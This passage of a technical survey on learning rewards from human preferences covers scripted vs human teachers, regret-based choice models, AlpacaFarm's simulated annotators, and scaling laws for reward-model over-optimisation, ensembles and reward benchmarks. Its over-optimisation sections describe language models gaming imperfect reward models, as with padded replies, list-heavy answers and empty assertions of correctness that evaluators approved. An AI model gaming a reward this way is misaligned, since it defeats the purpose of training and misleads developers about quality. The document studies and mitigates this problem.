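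An average can hide such differences. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores of 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with people. On one walking dataset, however, the score was 108.1 with scripted teachers and 90.8 with people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found only a small gap in a study with eight people. It also cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

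*Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers the total reward of each clip to help them decide between similar clips. This could have pushed their answers towards those of a scripted teacher, but in some comparisons most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the other one looked clumsy.

### Summed reward or regret

People may also care about where a clip leaves the robot. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that they judge by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

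regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best total reward still obtainable from a position. Suppose every step costs 1 and a van starts five steps from its destination:

| | Two steps towards it | Two steps away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −2 | −2 |
| V(end) | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

A person who judges by summed reward would be indifferent between the clips, while one who judges by regret would choose the first 98% of the time at k = 1. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair, with equal summed rewards and a regret of 4 for the worse clip, and predicts that its readers will prefer the better one.

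Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game and its rewards, then asked them to compare clips. After removing participants who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They tested two models of these preferences, one based on summed reward and the other on regret. They scored each model by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. Guessing scores 0.69, the summed reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model therefore described people better, but neither model predicted single choices well.

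Both models always led to nearly optimal behaviour in the game with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 20 to 90.

They also ran a deliberately circular test, in which each model learned from choices it had generated itself in 100 random versions of the game. The regret model did better at every dataset size. They present this as evidence of how well each model could work if people followed it perfectly, and a circular test can support that claim.

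Such a test can also reveal a failure that occurs even when the model of people is correct. In the van example, adding 2 to every reward raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount. The summed-reward formula therefore predicts the same choices, and no number of such choices can distinguish the new rewards from the original ones. But each step now has a reward of 1 instead of −1, so the best plan under the new rewards is never to arrive.

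For language models the distinction may matter less. Knox and colleagues note that the two models predict the same choices if both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete replies to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests training people to choose as the formula assumes, instead of changing the formula. Rewards learned from the choices of people trained to judge by summed reward still performed comparatively poorly.

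### When a nearly correct model gives the wrong reward

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out mathematically how accurate the model of people needs to be in methods that infer a reward from a person's actions. They assume unlimited data and ask whether the learned reward still ranks policies (rules for choosing actions) correctly.

| What the learner gets wrong | What it can still rely on |
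|---|---|
| The value of k in the noisy-choice formula | The full ranking of policies |
| The exact probabilities, though the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | The best policies, but not the rest of the ranking |
| Assuming perfect behaviour when the person falls short of it | Nothing guaranteed |
| The discount rate, or how actions affect the world | Nothing guaranteed |

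The discount rate is how much a reward keeps of its value for each step of delay. Suppose a person can take 91 points now or 100 points one step later, and values the later points at 90%. Taking them now is worth 91 and waiting is worth 90, so at k = 1 the person takes them now 73% of the time. A learner that assumes 92% needs rewards for which

R(now) − 0.92 R(later) = 1

Rewards of 93 and 100 fit the choices, but so do −91 and −100. At the person's real rate of 90%, the second pair makes waiting better, because 90% of −100 is −90, which is more than −91. A learner with the correct rate could also get the amounts wrong, but every pair that fitted the choices would favour taking the points now.

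Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. They had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to a maximum of 1. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance can be about 0.5, which means the two rewards are almost unrelated. The same holds for small errors about how actions affect the world.

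These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often they occur. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the rewards a learner may consider could exclude them, but the researcher would have to be sure that the true reward is still allowed. A simulation that gives the chooser and the learner the same discount rate can't reveal the problem.

### AlpacaFarm

No formula can measure the quality of an essay, so researchers training language models use other language models as annotators. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a ranking of training methods obtained this way carries over to human annotators.

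They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small language model, on 10,000 example replies. They then collected preferences between pairs of its replies to another 10,000 instructions, once from simulated annotators and once from crowdworkers. They trained models on each set of preferences.

The simulated annotators were 13 combinations of commercial language models and prompts. The pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, while another crowdworker agreed 66% of the time. For training, Dubois and colleagues flipped 25% of the simulated labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. This lowers the expected agreement to 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25, or about 58%.

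Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt matched human labels as often as the pool's labels did, but they were far more consistent than human labels. When Dubois and colleagues trained models on the single prompt's labels, more optimisation kept improving the results, whereas models trained on human labels eventually got worse. Training on the noisy pool's labels reproduced that decline. Agreement on individual labels is therefore not enough to validate a simulated annotator.

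The score is a win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which the annotators preferred a model's reply to that of OpenAI's Davinci003. Simulated annotators supplied the training labels and judged the results in the simulated column, while crowdworkers did both in the human column.

| Method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning with a reward model) | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO (trains on the preferences directly) | 46.8% | Not tested |
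| Best of 1,024 replies, chosen by a reward model | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tunes on replies chosen this way) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| 52,000 example replies, no preferences | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 example replies, no preferences | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME (fine-tunes on the preferred replies) | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark | 35.6% | Not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | 32.4% | Not tested |

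Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings. That figure includes models they had not trained, from GPT-4 to the original LLaMA, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. Without those models, the correlation is 0.94, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.99 because only six models remain. Four of the six learned from preferences, and these four came in the same order in both rankings, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

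PPO and DPO were the closest competitors in the simulation, but no human test compared them. Dubois and colleagues also left Quark and reward conditioning out of the human test because both had done poorly during development. The test therefore can't show whether the simulation makes good methods look bad, which is a serious risk for anyone using it to decide which methods to drop.

The ranking carried over much better than the trained models did. In the simulation, PPO beat the model it started from by 10 percentage points. When crowdworkers judged a PPO model trained on the simulated labels, it won 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the starting model. The win rate was 50% with training on the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% with training on human labels. The best settings for the learning algorithms also differed between simulated and human feedback.

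All the fine-tuned models started from LLaMA 7B, and the instructions were simple and needed only one reply. The crowdworkers qualified by agreeing with the researchers' labels more than 70% of the time, so they may not represent people in general. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer replies. The simulated annotators also favoured the first reply and replies from their own underlying model.

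### Simulated annotators and users in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies suggest that language models predict average preferences much better than individual ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and human rankings of models in 1,855 trials with 497 people. The models' overall scores from the simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.99, but the simulation predicted a person's rankings less accurately than that person's own repeated answers did.

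A simulator can match a group's overall preferences while often getting individuals wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer model A and 40 prefer model B. A simulator that assigns A to 60 people at random and B to the rest gets the totals exactly right, but on average it matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of individuals.

Giving the simulator examples of a person's earlier choices helps only a little. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), it raised accuracy from 45% to 48% on harmlessness and from 50% to 51% on helpfulness, where random guessing scores 33%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) predicted buyers' choices between two descriptions with 61.6% accuracy and beat chance for 79.2% of the buyers. Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. In *PanicToCalm* (2025), GPT-4o matched the majority of three experts on 88% of 50 pairs of counselling replies, although the experts agreed only moderately with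 one another.

Simulated users who hold a conversation or operate a system have to do more than choose between two texts. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested AI agents with simulated users and with people in the United States. With people, the agents succeeded 31% of the time on tasks they had always failed with simulated users, and 39% of the time on tasks where they had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users. The simulation therefore greatly exaggerated the difference in difficulty between the two groups of tasks.

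Some errors have a recognisable cause. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found that when a label on a web page resembles the wording of the task, a language model is better at predicting what the designer intended than what users actually do. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), simulated users often followed security rules too strictly. Real people disclose more when they have explicit control over their information, but in some versions of the simulation, users with such control disclosed less. According to the paper, simulated users are good enough for suggesting possible problems, but not for estimating the size of an effect.

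Researchers still use language models as the only annotators when they compare methods. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) does this to compare ways of choosing which pairs of replies to label, and the ranking depends on the measure. DeltaQwen, one of the methods, improved the fine-tuned model more than another, MaxMin, did (by 0.137 against 0.111), but improved the reward model much less (0.100 against 0.318). The comparison can't show which of these differences would remain if people supplied the preferences.

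A human check need not be expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, crowdworkers' training labels were a one-time cost of about $3,000, and evaluating each additional model cost $242. Researchers could use simulated annotators to narrow down a long list of methods, then run the best ones on human labels, along with one or two they had ruled out in simulation.

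## Optimising a learned reward when the true reward is simulated

In *AlpacaFarm*, models trained on human preferences got worse after enough optimisation. Researchers call it over-optimisation when training against an imperfect reward model first raises and then lowers the true quality of the outputs.

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose the reward model ranks ordinary replies correctly, but 1% of replies contain a trick, such as a very confident tone, that earns the top score even though the reply is worthless. The chance that at least one of n replies contains the trick is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 2% for n = 2, 15% for n = 16 and 77% for n = 147. Picking the highest-scoring reply therefore usually improves the result when n is small, but usually selects a worthless reply when n is large.

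Ordinary noise in the scores would not be enough. If a score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions with mean 0, the expected quality of a reply with score s is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and error have equal variances, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, so quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. Quality falls only if the errors get worse at high scores. For example, a reward model trained on short texts may learn that longer answers are better and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

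### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring the rise and fall takes a great many judgements of small differences, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model as the judge instead:

1. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward model.
2. A language model wrote pairs of replies to the same prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the reply it scored higher.
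3. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues suspected that the lack of any advantage for larger proxies here might be an artefact of their set-up, because it contradicted other internal results. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of change. Penalising the model for moving away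 from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

In one of their examples, the gold model scored a worse reply above the correct answer. The prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 replies, according to a small proxy, was the correct answer, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. This is only one riddle, so it is little evidence of how the gold model scores replies on average.

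### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model π and the starting model π₀. This is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over replies y from the optimised model, so it is 0 if the two models are identical. They defined d as the square root of this divergence.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Give every possible reply a rank u from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). The rank of a single random reply is spread evenly over this range, while the highest of n ranks has density n uⁿ⁻¹. If there are no ties, then

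KL = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

They fitted one curve for each method, with R as the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gains, and b how quickly the proxy's errors eat into them. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives:

| n | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
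| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b) = 2. The peak is therefore at a KL of 4, which corresponds to taking the best of about 147 samples. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods.

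Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the formula holds for larger n in the same experiment, but it can't show whether the formula holds for human judges.

### How much of the curve carries over

The rise and fall has the best support, because it also appears on tasks with checkable answers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. The reward depended on how likely the same model was to answer "yes" when asked if a solution was correct. True accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed much later in training while the reward continued to increase. By then the solutions contained empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this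 is the correct answer". Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, also found over-optimisation with many reward models on programming problems, using at most 32 samples per problem.

The fall is not inevitable, however. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n sampling as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

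n\* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n\* is about 7, but it rises to about 3,000 if the larger standard deviation is 1.25. If correct answers have the higher mean and vary at least as much as wrong ones, accuracy keeps rising. A gold-model experiment can therefore show that over-optimisation happens, but whether and how soon it happens with a particular reward model depends on that model's highest scores.

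There is less evidence for the curve's exact shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the truth. The reinforcement learning curve fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about equally well. These results support a curve that rises and then bends down, but don't show which formula is right.

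The same problem affects a newer law about data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the best achievable gain should grow roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6, so extra data helps slowly. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain under best-of-n sampling, and log M explained 99.0%. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The paper also used the gold scores to find each peak, which someone with only a proxy can't do, so its figures describe the gain from stopping at the ideal moment.

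The coefficients are the least likely to carry over, since they already change with the size of the proxy and the amount of data. In the worked example, a small error does little harm because the curve is flat near its peak. Someone who estimates b as 0.225 when it is 0.25 will draw about 380 samples instead of 147 and lose about 1% of the gain. But if they estimate b as 0.25 when it is 0.5, they will draw 147 samples instead of about 6 and lose the entire gain. A developer needs at least a rough estimate of b from the real judge.

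Gao and colleagues listed validating the synthetic setting as future work in 2022, and Aouad and colleagues did the same for human preferences in 2026. A direct test need not be very large. People could compare the starting model's replies with replies that a reward model trained on human labels picked as the best of n, for six values of n. Detecting a fall in the win rate from 60% to 55% with 80% power takes about 1,500 votes for each n, or roughly 9,000 in total. Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 votes in six days for a different experiment.

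### Ensembles under a gold model and with human labels

Researchers can also use gold-model experiments to compare remedies for over-optimisation. A popular remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that the models make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five proxies under a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The proxies in an ensemble learned from the same labels and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, as in *AlpacaFarm*.

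They combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean − λ × variance

With best-of-n sampling, taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement led to no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples. Taking the mean still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, final gold scores were up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

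These methods work when the members make different mistakes. Suppose five members score a worthless reply whose true score is 0, and λ = 0.5:

| Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The cautious methods almost remove the error when only one of the five ensemble members makes it, but none of the methods helps much when all five do. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes more generally that disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. Adding members doesn't solve this either. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy that maximises the biased average score.

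Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on human-labelled data instead. They pretrained five versions of a language model with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members, like those of Coste and colleagues, differed only in fine-tuning.

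Ensembles again beat single reward models. When choosing the best of 64 summaries, the largest single models achieved an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting model. Averaging five members with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and separate pretraining raised it to 90%. But even the more diverse ensembles did not stop the language model from exploiting errors that their members had in common:

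- Replies from an assistant trained to be helpful came to contain lists about half the time. In the human-labelled data, only about 8% of replies did, whether people had preferred them or not.
- Summaries trained for quality became twice as long and copied more of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Ensembles therefore still beat single reward models outside the gold-model experiment, but they no longer practically eliminated over-optimisation.

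The gold-model design probably favours ensembles in two ways. Human labelling mistakes often follow patterns that all the ensemble's members can learn, whereas randomly flipped labels don't. And if the gold model overrates long replies, a proxy that does the same is correct by definition, so their shared preference isn't counted as an error. Gao and colleagues had warned that results might not transfer because reward models' errors are correlated.

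The two ensemble studies also differ in their models, tasks and training procedures, so labels may not explain the whole contrast. Eisenstein and colleagues used language models, not people, to judge the final outputs. A judge trained on the same preference data as the ensembles detected less over-optimisation than one that was not. A study could isolate the effect of the labels by training the same ensembles once on gold labels and once on human labels for the same *AlpacaFarm* replies, then having people judge both results.

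The maths experiment by Rentschler and Roberts avoids the problem of an unreliable judge. They averaged the verdicts of four evaluators, including models from different developers, and accuracy still collapsed. The model had found bad solutions that most of the evaluators approved of. But they tested only the average, which had also failed under the gold model with noisy labels. Taking the lowest score might have worked better. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for some problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable with answers for 10% of the problems and declined only slightly with answers for 1%.

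### Predicting the result from a benchmark score

Training a language model against every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark score. Most benchmarks measure how often a reward model prefers the better of several replies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions whether this accuracy predicts the quality of a language model trained against the reward model.

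The reward model from the opening example shows why it may not. It misjudges a random pair only when exactly one reply contains the trick, which happens 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 2% of the time. Its accuracy would be about 98%, higher than that of a model that makes harmless errors on 10% of pairs. Yet when choosing among 147 samples, it picks a worthless reply 77% of the time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy is too coarse a measure because different errors affect training differently.

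Frick and colleagues checked the prediction with human votes. They used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, and the public compared their responses without knowing which model was which. The best copy scored 38 points above the original model, which means winning about 55% of comparisons against it. Four of the nine scored below the original, by margins small enough to be chance.

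*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested many more reward models, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared how well two benchmarks predicted results from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
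| PPE (Frick and colleagues), best overall measure | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| M-RewardBench | 17 | GRPO | Below 0.32 |
| CARE | 17 | GRPO | Above 0.77 |

The approximate formula used earlier gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.95 for PPE and 0.82 to 0.91 for RewardBench 2. The PPE figure is probably also too high, because Frick and colleagues compared many measures on the same nine models and reported the best. They also found that the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human votes, but they had chosen the reward models for their high scores on it, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation hard to detect.

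The strong result for RewardBench 2 applies to light optimisation, since choosing the best of 16 replies has a KL of only 1.8. Malik and colleagues also trained models with PPO, using 17 of the reward models, and the benchmark predicted those results much less well. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results, as long as they came from the same family as the language model and had learned from similar prompts. Otherwise, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

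Later work also found that accuracy can miss important differences between reward models. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better chat model. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the language model's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that explain their verdicts. On one benchmark, accuracy correlated at 0.37 with training results, while a score that also included whether the explanations were sound correlated at 0.95. However, all the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, so they varied too little to predict much.

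A developer can use a benchmark to rule out weak reward models, then try the remaining ones in short training runs on the actual language model. Tracking simple features during those runs, such as reply length and the share of replies with lists, helps because a sharp change can reveal over-optimisation even when every reward model in an ensemble gives high scores.
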